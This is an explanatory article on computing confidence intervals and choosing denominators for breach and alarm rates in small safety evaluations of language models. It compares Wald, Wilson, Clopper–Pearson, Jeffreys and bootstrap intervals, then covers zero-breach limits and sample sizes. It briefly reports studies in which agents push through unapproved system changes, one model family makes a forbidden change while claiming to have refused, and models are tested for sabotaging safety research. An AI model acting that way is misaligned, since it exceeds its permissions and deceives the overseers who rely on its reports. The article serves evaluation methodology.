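# Reporting confidence intervals and alarm-share denominators in small-sample safety evaluations of language models

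## What breach rates and alarm rates measure, and why small counts leave them uncertain

In a safety evaluation, evaluators put a language model in a test scenario where it could do something its developer or operator forbids, and record what it does. A model can respond differently to the same scenario, so they run each scenario several times and report a rate, such as forbidden actions per hundred runs. AI companies publish these rates when they release a model, and government institutes and academic researchers publish their own. Readers use them to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy or behaves better than its predecessor.

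Many of these rates are rough estimates because they come from a few dozen runs. They also depend on whether the denominator includes responses that fit no category, which is easy to overlook. Two evaluators can agree about every response and still publish very different percentages if only one of them includes those responses.

### Trials, breaches and alarms

A *trial* is one run of the model on one test scenario, ending in one recorded outcome. The *grader* is the person, program or model that assigns the outcome. A trial is a *breach* if the model does what the test forbids, and an *alarm* if the model flags, reports or warns of the problem. A response that the grading rule assigns to neither category is *unclassified*.

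Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave AI agents (language models that act through software tools) a task that fits this scheme. The agent handles a change to a simulated company's IT systems that needs a review board's approval. Pushing the change through without approval is a breach. Telling a supervisor that the approval was missing would be an alarm, though Khurdi did not count alarms. Many responses would be neither, such as stopping with a vague question or hitting the output limit halfway.

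Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. A second model plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try another approach, so one scenario can produce several branches with different outcomes. The team kept separate figures for the outcome on the last branch, the outcome on any branch, and the average over all branches.

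*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a case where the unit of a rate matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so 4 in 328 is a rate per prompt. The rate per response is closer to what users encounter, but nobody outside the company can calculate it because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

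In an invented example, condition A, an evaluator runs eight prompts five times each, for a total of 40 trials. The grader records 4 breaches, 12 alarms and 24 unclassified responses.

| Figure | Definition | Condition A (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach rate | breaches divided by all trials | 4/40 = 10% |
| Alarm rate | alarms divided by all trials | 12/40 = 30% |
| Alarm share | alarms divided by alarms plus breaches | 12/16 = 75% |
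| Classified fraction | alarms plus breaches, divided by all trials | 16/40 = 40% |

The alarm rate and the alarm share have the same numerator, 12 alarms. A reader who sees only "75%" may think the model raised the alarm in three out of four trials, when it did so in fewer than one in three. Which of the two figures is more useful depends on the question and on what happened in the 24 unclassified trials.

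Those 24 trials are not evidence of good behaviour. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), which compares automated graders, adopts the same convention: when a grader returns no verdict, the case does not count as harmless. (The paper uses "coverage" for the share of cases with a verdict, which is the classified fraction above. In statistics the word has another meaning, explained below.)

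The definitions also assume that each trial belongs to exactly one category. Khurdi found that one model family carried out the forbidden change while saying that it had refused. A grader reading only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, but Khurdi's program compared the database before and after the run and recorded damage. A model could also commit a breach and then report it, which would put the trial in two categories.

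If two of the four breaches in condition A also contained an alarm, the breach rate and the alarm rate would still be 10% and 30%, because both are calculated over all 40 trials. The alarm share, however, would depend on how the evaluator counts the overlap. Of the 14 distinct classified responses, 12 contain an alarm, or 86%. An evaluator who adds alarms to breaches counts two responses twice and gets 12 of 16, or 75%. If the evaluator grades responses containing both as breaches only, 10 alarms remain, so the share is 10 of 14, or 71%, and the alarm rate drops to 25%. Where overlap is possible, an evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by publishing four counts: breach only, alarm only, both, and neither.

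### The binomial model

The 10% breach rate in condition A describes only the 40 responses collected. Readers usually want to know the true rate, which is how often the model would breach over an unlimited number of trials of the same kind. The observed rate is an estimate of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw this distinction for attack success rates, the share of attempts to get past a model's safeguards that succeed. On their account, the true rate depends on the population of prompts and the criterion for success as well as on the model. The 10% breach rate is therefore specific to this model, this sort of prompt, these settings and this grading rule.

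The binomial model links the true rate to the count. It treats each trial as the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "breach" with probability *p*. The probability of exactly *k* breaches in *n* trials is then

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* breaches among *n* trials. With a true rate of 10%, any particular sequence of 4 breaches and 36 other outcomes has probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9³⁶, which is tiny. There are 91,390 such sequences, and together they have a probability of 20.6%. The same formula works for alarms, with "alarm" on one side of the coin and everything else on the other.

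The model assumes that the probability of a breach is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent, so a breach in one does not change the probability of a breach in another.

Prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a breach, so the probability is not constant across them. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated a success probability for each of 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, the average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest values, but the distribution of the individual probabilities changed a great deal. The same average can therefore come from very different sets of individual probabilities.

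Such differences cause no problem when an evaluator draws a new prompt at random for each trial, because *p* is then the average over prompts. Condition A uses each prompt five times, which is harder to defend. Its 4 breaches might come from four prompts that each produced one, or from a single prompt that produced a breach in four of its five runs. In the latter case, the 40 trials provide much less information about other prompts than 40 trials with different prompts would, and an interval that ignores the repetition will usually be too narrow.

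Evaluators can design an evaluation to make its runs partly independent. Khurdi built a fresh database for every run, so that nothing an agent did in one run could affect the next.

Switching off a model's randomness does not remove the uncertainty. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) notes that some models give varying answers even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. A perfectly repeatable model would still leave uncertainty, because the prompts are a sample from all the prompts that the evaluator could have written. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) applies the binomial model to that case.

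### How far the count moves by chance

Suppose the true breach rate is 10% and both assumptions hold. The binomial formula gives the following probabilities for a test of 40 trials.

| Breaches in 40 trials | Observed breach rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 10% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 15% | 10.7% |
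| 7 | 17.5% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 9 or more | 22.5% or more | 1.5% |

The test produces the correct figure, 10%, only about one time in five. The result falls between 5% and 15% in 82% of experiments and between 2.5% and 20% in 97%. Two laboratories could run the same test on the same model and find 2 breaches and 7 breaches without either making a mistake.

The standard deviation is the usual measure of this spread. For a count it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which here is 1.9 breaches, or 4.7 percentage points on the rate. The standard deviation of the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it to 2.4 points takes four times as many trials, or 160.

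The spread would vanish if every model either always or never breached in a given scenario, and one trial would then settle the matter. Khurdi's results count against that hope. On the approval task Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 12 of 32 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16, and no combination of model and task in the main analysis caused damage every time. At a rate of 5 in 32, a single run looks clean 84% of the time. (Khurdi's plan, fixed in advance, classed the two Claude models as exploratory.)

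Small groups within a larger study have the same weakness. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents break workplace rules, reports results by model and type of risk, mostly with 28 runs in each group. In a group of 28, one extra violation raises the rate by 3.6 percentage points.

### What a confidence interval claims

In practice, the evaluator knows the count and has to infer the true rate from it. Suppose 4 of 40 trials end in a breach. A true rate of 5% would produce 4 or more breaches in 14% of such experiments, and a true rate of 20% would produce 4 or fewer in 8%. Neither result would be very surprising, so the evaluator cannot rule out either rate. A true rate of 1%, by contrast, would produce 4 or more breaches in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

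A *confidence interval* is roughly the range of rates that remain plausible given the observed count. For the 4 breaches in 40 trials of condition A, one standard method gives a 95% interval from 4% to 23%. More exactly, a confidence interval is computed by a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate in a stated proportion of repeated experiments. If a thousand evaluators each ran a fresh set of 40 trials and applied a good 95% procedure, about 950 of their intervals would contain the true rate, but no evaluator would know whether their own interval did.

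*Coverage* is the proportion of experiments in which a procedure's interval actually contains the true rate, which can differ from the stated 95%. For example, at 40 trials, the best-known textbook formula gives an interval that contains 10% when the test finds between 2 and 9 breaches, and misses it otherwise. If the true rate is 10%, 91% of experiments produce counts in that range, so the formula's coverage at that rate is 91%.

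The true rate is a fixed number that the interval from 4% to 23% either contains or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies in that range. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, as in Bayesian statistics. Reading the 95% as that probability is common enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) included confidence intervals in a guide to misinterpretations, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value. It also found that people who see intervals make fewer flat claims that an effect does or does not exist than people who see significance tests.

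An interval also accounts only for chance variation between trials. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successful attacks in 150 prompts give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, but warn that the real uncertainty is probably much larger, since prompts in actual use may not resemble the test prompts. If a grader misses half the breaches, a large enough sample will still give a narrow interval around the wrong breach rate.

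### Why tests stay small and uncertainty goes unreported

The obvious reason for small samples is the amount of computation that evaluations require. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that tested attacks on as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and note that one widely used automated attack needs 256,000 passes through the network for each prompt. Agent evaluations can also require many long runs, since each added model or task needs its own. Khurdi's study had 2,128 runs, but they were divided among nine models and twenty tasks, which left 8 to 32 runs for most combinations.

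Grading also takes time. Souly and colleagues used a language model to flag possible sabotage, but when people checked a subset of the flagged cases, every case they checked was a false alarm, so the team relied on human review for its results. Even a fairly large test can yield very few breaches when breaches are rare. A model that breaches once in a hundred trials will produce an average of 0.4 breaches in a test of 40.

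*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the statistics for language model evaluations, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to report an uncertainty measure and the number of runs. Evaluators have been slow to adopt these recommendations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, including safety tests, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Its sample ends in 2024, but *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) still describes a single accuracy figure per model as the dominant practice.

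Companies report confidence intervals and counts inconsistently. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three company reports that each used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for the test, but OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. A missing interval is a minor fault if the report gives the counts, because any reader can then compute one, but the counts are often missing too. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found just one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harm.

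## Computing a confidence interval for one rate

A confidence interval for a single rate needs only two numbers, the count *k* and the number of trials *n*. The usual methods give almost the same answer when *n* is in the thousands, but at 20 or 40 trials they can differ enough to change a reader's conclusion. The method most people learn first performs worst at these sample sizes.

### The Wald interval

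The standard deviation of an observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate. The evaluator does not know *p*, so the Wald method substitutes the observed rate, *p̂* = *k*/*n*. The result is the *standard error*. In large samples the observed rate follows a bell-shaped normal distribution (this is the central limit theorem), and it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wald interval is therefore

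*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

For the 4 breaches in 40 trials of condition A, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/40) = 0.0474. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.3 percentage points and an interval from 0.7% to 19.3%.

The formula fails at small counts. With 0 breaches in 20 trials, *p̂* is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 clean trials proved that the model never breaches. With 1 breach in 20, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, but a breach rate can't be negative. Evaluators often cut the lower limit off at zero, but that doesn't change the upper limit, which usually matters more for safety.

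Both faults come from using the observed rate to estimate the standard error. When a test happens to produce too few breaches, *p̂* is too low, and for rates below 50% the standard error is too small as well. The interval is then centred too low and too narrow to make up for it.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should not use intervals based on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. They find that these intervals usually understate uncertainty dramatically in small tests of language models. They also note that evaluators who report error bars typically use this method.

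### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard deviation from each candidate value of *p* instead of from the observed rate. It contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. Statisticians call the check on each candidate the score test, and collecting the values that pass is "inverting" the test.

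The limits are the two values of *p* that only just pass, so they satisfy

(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96

Expanding both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation in *p*:

(1 + *z*²/*n*) *p*² − (2*p̂* + *z*²/*n*) *p* + *p̂*² = 0

Its two solutions are

*p* = [ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 4 breaches in 40 trials, *z*² is 3.8416 and the calculation goes as follows.

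1. The first two terms in the brackets are 0.1 + 3.8416/80 = 0.1480.
2. Under the square root are 0.09/40 = 0.00225 and 3.8416/6400 = 0.00060. They add up to 0.00285, and the root is 0.0534.
3. Multiplying the root by 1.96 gives 0.1046.
4. The denominator is 1 + 3.8416/40 = 1.0960.
5. The lower limit is (0.1480 − 0.1046)/1.0960 = 0.040, and the upper limit is (0.1480 + 0.1046)/1.0960 = 0.231.

The 95% interval is 4.0% to 23.1%. If the true rate were 23.1%, the observed rate would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the observed 10% would be 1.96 standard deviations, or 13.1 points, below the true rate. If the true rate were 4.0%, the standard deviation would be only 3.1 points, and 10% would be about 1.96 standard deviations above the true rate.

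The Wilson interval extends 6 points below the observed rate of 10% and 13 points above it. The upper side is longer because higher true rates produce more scatter, so they can be further from the observed rate and still be compatible with the data. The limits always stay between 0% and 100%, and the interval has a positive width even when the count is zero.

### Three alternatives

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which *k* or more breaches would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would have that probability. For 4 breaches in 40 trials, the limits are 2.8% and 23.7%. When the count is zero, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 16.8% for 20 trials. Computing the limits for other counts requires software.

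The *Agresti–Coull interval* corrects the Wald formula by adding imaginary data. The evaluator adds *z*²/2 to both the number of breaches and the number of other outcomes, then applies the Wald formula to the new totals. At the 95% level, *z*²/2 is about 1.92, so this is close to adding two of each. The interval has the same midpoint as Wilson's and is never shorter than it.

The *Jeffreys interval* comes from Bayesian statistics. Its limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1. By convention, the lower limit is 0 when *k* is 0.

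| Method | 0 of 20 | 4 of 40 (breaches, condition A, invented) | 12 of 40 (alarms, condition A, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.7% to 19.3% | 15.8% to 44.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 18.1% to 45.4% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0% to 19.0% | 3.4% to 23.6% | 18.0% to 45.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 11.7% | 3.5% to 22.0% | 17.6% to 45.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 16.6% to 46.5% |

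(For 0 of 20 the Agresti–Coull formula gives a lower limit of −2.9%, which the table replaces with 0%.)

For 4 or 12 breaches or alarms in 40, the four alternatives to the Wald interval give limits within two percentage points of each other, so the choice among them makes little difference to what an evaluator reports. They differ more when the count is zero, where the upper limit ranges from 11.7% to 19.0%.

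### An exact coverage calculation

Readers can check the quality of these intervals by using the binomial formula to calculate their coverage at any assumed true rate. This involves computing the interval for each possible count, then adding up the probabilities of the counts whose interval contains the assumed rate. The following table shows this calculation for 20 trials and a true breach rate of 5%, with the intervals that miss 5% in bold.

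| Breaches in 20 | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | **0% to 0%** | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 | 37.7% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 2 | 18.9% | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 3 | 6.0% | −0.6% to 30.6% | **5.2% to 36.0%** | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 2.5% to 37.5% | **8.1% to 41.6%** | **5.7% to 43.7%** |
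| 5 or more | 0.3% | **all miss** | **all miss** | **all miss** |
| Coverage | | 64% | 92% | 98% |

Nearly all of the Wald interval's failures come from a count of zero. At a true breach rate of 5%, more than a third of experiments produce no breaches, and in each of them the Wald interval contains only zero. An evaluator using it would understate the danger while the estimate looked exact.

The Wilson interval misses the true rate of 5% when the test finds 3 or more breaches, which happens 7.5% of the time. Every miss overstates the breach rate, though at 3 breaches the miss is narrow, with a lower limit of 5.2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval includes 5% at 3 breaches, which accounts for the whole difference between 92% and 98% coverage.

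No method can give exactly 95% coverage here, because the coverage has to be a sum of probabilities from the second column, and no such sum falls between 92% and 98%.

The differences are smaller at 40 trials and a true rate of 10%, where coverage is 91% for Wald, 94% for Wilson and 97% for Clopper–Pearson.

### What Brown, Cai and DasGupta found

The standard reference on choosing a method is *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001). It showed that the Wald interval, already known to do badly for rates near 0% or 100%, has erratic coverage over the whole range, and that more data does not reliably fix this. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%.

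Their example of a rare event is close to a realistic breach rate. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the Wald upper limit for a single breach is roughly 2.96/*n*, which is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. The interval from an experiment with exactly one breach therefore contains the true rate at 591 trials but not at 592.

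Textbooks usually restrict the formula to samples with enough observations, for example at least 5 or 10 expected successes and the same minimum for failures. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from 11 popular texts and found them defective. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, the 20 expected successes easily satisfy most of the rules, but coverage is only 91.9%.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. Above 40, it finds that Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull perform about equally well, and it recommends Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest to present. It also prefers Agresti–Coull to Wald at small samples, although Agresti–Coull is noticeably longer than Wilson and Jeffreys there. The follow-up theory paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), confirms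 that Agresti–Coull has the greatest expected length among the alternatives it compares. Since software calculates all of these intervals instantly, simplicity is a weak reason to change method at 41 trials. An evaluator can use Wilson throughout. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull preferred it for statistical practice in a comment printed with the 2001 paper, and kept their own interval for elementary teaching.

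Brown and colleagues also found flaws in the two intervals they recommend for small samples. The Jeffreys upper limit at a count of zero is too low. With 20 trials, it is 11.7%. If the true rate is 12%, 8% of experiments will have no breaches, the interval will miss the true rate in all of them, and overall coverage falls to 90%. Their modified Jeffreys interval replaces that limit with the Clopper–Pearson value, 16.8%. The Wilson lower limit at a count of one is too high. With 40 trials, it is 0.44%. If a model's true breach rate is 4 in 1,000, every 40-trial test with at least one breach will give a Wilson interval entirely above the true rate, and coverage is 85%.

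### Guaranteed or average coverage

The journal printed the 2001 paper with comments from other statisticians. They agreed that the Wald interval should no longer be used, but some disputed what should replace it.

Brown and colleagues called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above the stated 95%. George Casella objected to the intervals they preferred because their coverage falls below the stated level at some true rates. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little.

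The critics pointed to more refined exact intervals rather than defending Clopper–Pearson itself. They especially favored one due to Blyth, Still and Casella, which is shorter but also has coverage that never falls below 95%. Corcoran and Mehta calculated that guaranteeing coverage adds little to an interval's length. In a comparison at 25 trials, the Jeffreys interval was on average at most 2.5 percentage points shorter than the two exact intervals they examined.

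In their reply, Brown and colleagues said that the same comparison showed exact intervals up to 8% or 10% longer, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models only approximate reality, so a claim of 95% coverage usually means "about 95%", and an evaluator should aim as close to that as possible. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes accurate enough for an exact guarantee to be meaningful.

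Safety evaluations give reasons to side with each camp, depending on what the evaluator wants to say.

A safety claim usually relies on one limit of the interval. "The breach rate is below 24%" relies on the upper limit, and the serious error is a true rate above that limit. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit falls below the true rate in at most 2.5% of experiments, whatever the true rate is. The Wilson interval doesn't guarantee this, because its error rates at the two ends tend to offset each other, which keeps the total near 5% but allows either one to exceed 2.5%.

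The alarm rate in condition A is an example. An evaluator who wants to claim that the model raises the alarm at least some percentage of the time needs the lower limit, which is 18.1% by Wilson and 16.6% by Clopper–Pearson. If the true alarm rate were 18.0%, 4.5% of tests would produce 12 or more alarms, and the Wilson lower limit would be too high in all of them. That is nearly twice the 2.5% that a reader would expect. (An evaluator who plans from the start to use only one limit can compute a one-sided version.)

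Average coverage is also a questionable standard for breach rates. Brown and colleagues average over all true rates from 0% to 100% with equal weight, so half the weight goes to rates above 50%. Many safety tests concern rates of a few percent, close to where the coverage of the Wilson and unmodified Jeffreys intervals falls lowest.

Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better choice for a claim that a rate is below or above some threshold, and its interval is only slightly wider. For the breaches in condition A, the upper limit rises from 23.1% to 23.7% and the interval becomes 9% wider. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, chose it for this reason, to put rigorous bounds on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They also note that when harmful responses are very rare, a sample will usually contain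 none, and the lower limit is then zero, which is true but uninformative. Most of their paper develops another way to find a useful lower bound, by searching for harmful continuations and adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to them.

The Wilson interval suits descriptive tables, where readers compare many rates and nobody bases a decision on a single limit. Intervals that are systematically too wide would make the results look vaguer than they are. Yang and Wang (2026) use Wilson intervals in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* to report how often language models reject physically impossible engineering designs. In one condition, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 20 impossible beam designs. The Wilson interval for 20 of 20 runs from 83.9% to 100%, whereas the Wald interval would have been 100% to 100%.

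The Clopper–Pearson guarantee also depends on the binomial model, and the repeated prompts in condition A may violate that model's assumptions. The reply by Brown and colleagues is persuasive here, because the method is not exact if the model is wrong. Correcting for the repetition can easily change the interval more than switching from Wilson to Clopper–Pearson does.

### Intervals from a prior

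A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates the evaluator considered plausible before the test.

The beta distribution is the usual prior for a rate because it keeps the arithmetic simple. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the test finds *k* breaches in *n* trials, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The parameters *a* and *b* act like counts of breaches and non-breaches seen before the test. Beta(1, 1), the flat prior, treats all rates as equally plausible. Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior, has the weight of only one trial and puts more of its probability near 0% and 100%.

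With the flat prior, the 4 breaches in 40 trials of condition A give a posterior of Beta(5, 37). The middle 95% of that distribution, called a *credible interval*, runs from 4.1% to 23.1%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The posterior also supports statements that a confidence interval does not, such as that the breach rate has a 93% probability of being below 20%.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this model to language models in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They give each prompt its own rate and beta prior, then combine the posteriors into summaries of the whole test, such as the number of prompts the language model refuses more than 95% of the time. Their paper extends an earlier workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues.

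They used the flat prior when comparing two models' answers, because they had little idea which one the grader would prefer. For refusals of harmful requests, they used Beta(½, ½), because they expected a model to refuse a given request either almost always or almost never.

The choice of prior matters most when there is little data. At 4 breaches in 40, switching from the flat prior to Jeffreys lowers the upper limit from 23.1% to 22.0%. At 0 in 20, the same switch lowers it from 16.1% to 11.7%, and a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior lowers it to about 5%. These last three limits differ only because of the prior, which largely determines how quickly the posterior falls off above zero when the data contain no breaches.

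Kher and colleagues tested five symmetric priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), and measured how much the average error of their estimates depended on the choice. They estimated how many of 27 web research questions the model answers correctly more than 90% of the time. The average error differed between the best and worst priors by 5.0 questions with two runs per question and by 3.3 questions with five.

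The prior had a far larger effect on the estimate of how many of 100 harmful prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time. Even with five runs per prompt, the average error differed by 60 prompts between the best and worst priors. Five refusals in five runs cannot establish a refusal rate above 95%. Under the flat prior, the probability that the rate is that high is only 26%. A prior that favours extreme rates raises that probability, so the estimate depends mainly on the prior.

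An evaluator who reports a credible interval should name the prior and, when the breach count is near zero, also report the interval under a second prior. A prior that strongly favours low breach rates needs independent evidence, because otherwise the evaluator has assumed part of the conclusion.

The Bayesian approach has an advantage when evaluators decide as they go how many trials to run. Kher and colleagues use the results so far to choose the next prompt. They point out that the posterior remains valid under this procedure, whereas the usual confidence intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. An evaluator who runs trials until the result looks good and then computes a Wilson interval cannot count on 95% coverage.

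The Jeffreys interval can also be explained without priors. The Clopper–Pearson method includes the full probability of the observed count when it calculates each tail. Counting only half of that probability gives a slightly shorter interval, called the mid-P interval, and Brown and colleagues show that the Jeffreys limits are very close to it. This is why the Jeffreys interval, although Bayesian, has good frequentist coverage.

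### The bootstrap

Many evaluators use the *percentile bootstrap* because it needs no formula and works for almost any statistic. A program draws a new sample of *n* outcomes, with replacement, from the *n* recorded ones. It calculates the rate in the new sample and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these rates.

If all the trials had the same outcome, every new sample will be identical to the original. With 0 breaches in 20 trials, every sample has a breach rate of 0%, so the interval is 0% to 0%, the same as the Wald interval. With 20 alarms in 20 trials, the interval is 100% to 100%. Drawing more samples does not help, because the recorded data contain no example of the other outcome.

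The bootstrap also performs poorly when the rarer outcome occurs only a few times. For a simple rate, the number of breaches in a resample follows a binomial distribution with the observed rate as its true rate. For condition A that rate is 10%, and the interval runs from 1 breach to 8, or 2.5% to 20%. The upper limit is 3 points below Wilson's because the bootstrap, like the Wald interval, uses the spread at the observed rate and ignores the wider spread that a higher true rate would produce. With 1 breach in 20, about 36% of the resamples contain no breach, and the interval is 0% to 15%, compared with a Wilson interval of 0.9% to 23.6%.

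For a single rate, the bootstrap takes thousands of calculations to produce an interval about as unreliable as Wald's. It is more useful for statistics that have no simple formula, but even then it needs a reasonable number of both outcomes in the data.

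## Reporting zero breaches and choosing the number of trials

A model that breaches fairly often can still have an observed breach rate of 0% in a small test by luck. If its true breach rate is 10%, a 20-trial test will find no breaches 12% of the time. A test with no breaches is therefore most useful for the upper limit it puts on the breach rate.

### The upper limit after a clean run

If the true breach rate is *p*, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

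(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 trials this gives 13.9%. Any higher breach rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* in 1983. The approximation is always slightly too high, so it is conservative. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing that zero observed events do not imply zero risk, and notes that Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to report upper limits for complications that had not yet occurred.

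The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 of 20 has an upper end of 16.8%, which is higher than the one-sided 95% limit. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which is the end that matters for the claim. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator should choose between them before the test and report which one was used.

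| Clean trials | Rule of three | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.2% |

The upper limit also depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many records in a collection match a description, uses a 90% upper limit of about 2.3/*n* when its sample contains no matches. At 90% confidence, 20 trials with no breaches would give an upper limit of 10.9%.

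### How many trials a claim needs

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of clean trials that an evaluator needs to claim a breach rate below *p*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

If the test produces one breach, the evaluator needs more trials to make the claim. Under the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, the probability of one or no breaches at rate *p* must be at most 5%.

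| Claim, at 95% confidence | No breaches | One breach | Two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate below 5% | 59 trials | 93 trials | 124 trials |
| Breach rate below 1% | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |
| Breach rate below 0.1% | 2,995 trials | 4,742 trials | 6,294 trials |

Allowing one breach raises the required number of trials by a little under 60%, from 59 to 93. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) calls a test that tolerates no events a zero-acceptance experiment, and describes it as standard for disease control in animal facilities. This design needs the fewest trials, but it fails many models whose true breach rate is low enough to pass. A model with a true breach rate of 1% is well below a 5% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a breach. Its chance of passing rises to 76% with 93 trials and one breach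 allowed, and to 87% with 124 trials and two allowed. An evaluator who expects a low but nonzero breach rate should plan for one of the larger tests.

### Adding trials and stopping early

These requirements assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose an evaluator plans 59 trials, finds one breach, and adds 34 more, hoping to reach 93 without another breach. The model then has two chances to pass. If its true rate is exactly 5%, it passes at 59 trials with probability 4.85% and at 93 with probability 2.63%, so the chance of a wrong claim is about 7.5%. A third chance, at 124 trials with two breaches, raises it to 9.3%.

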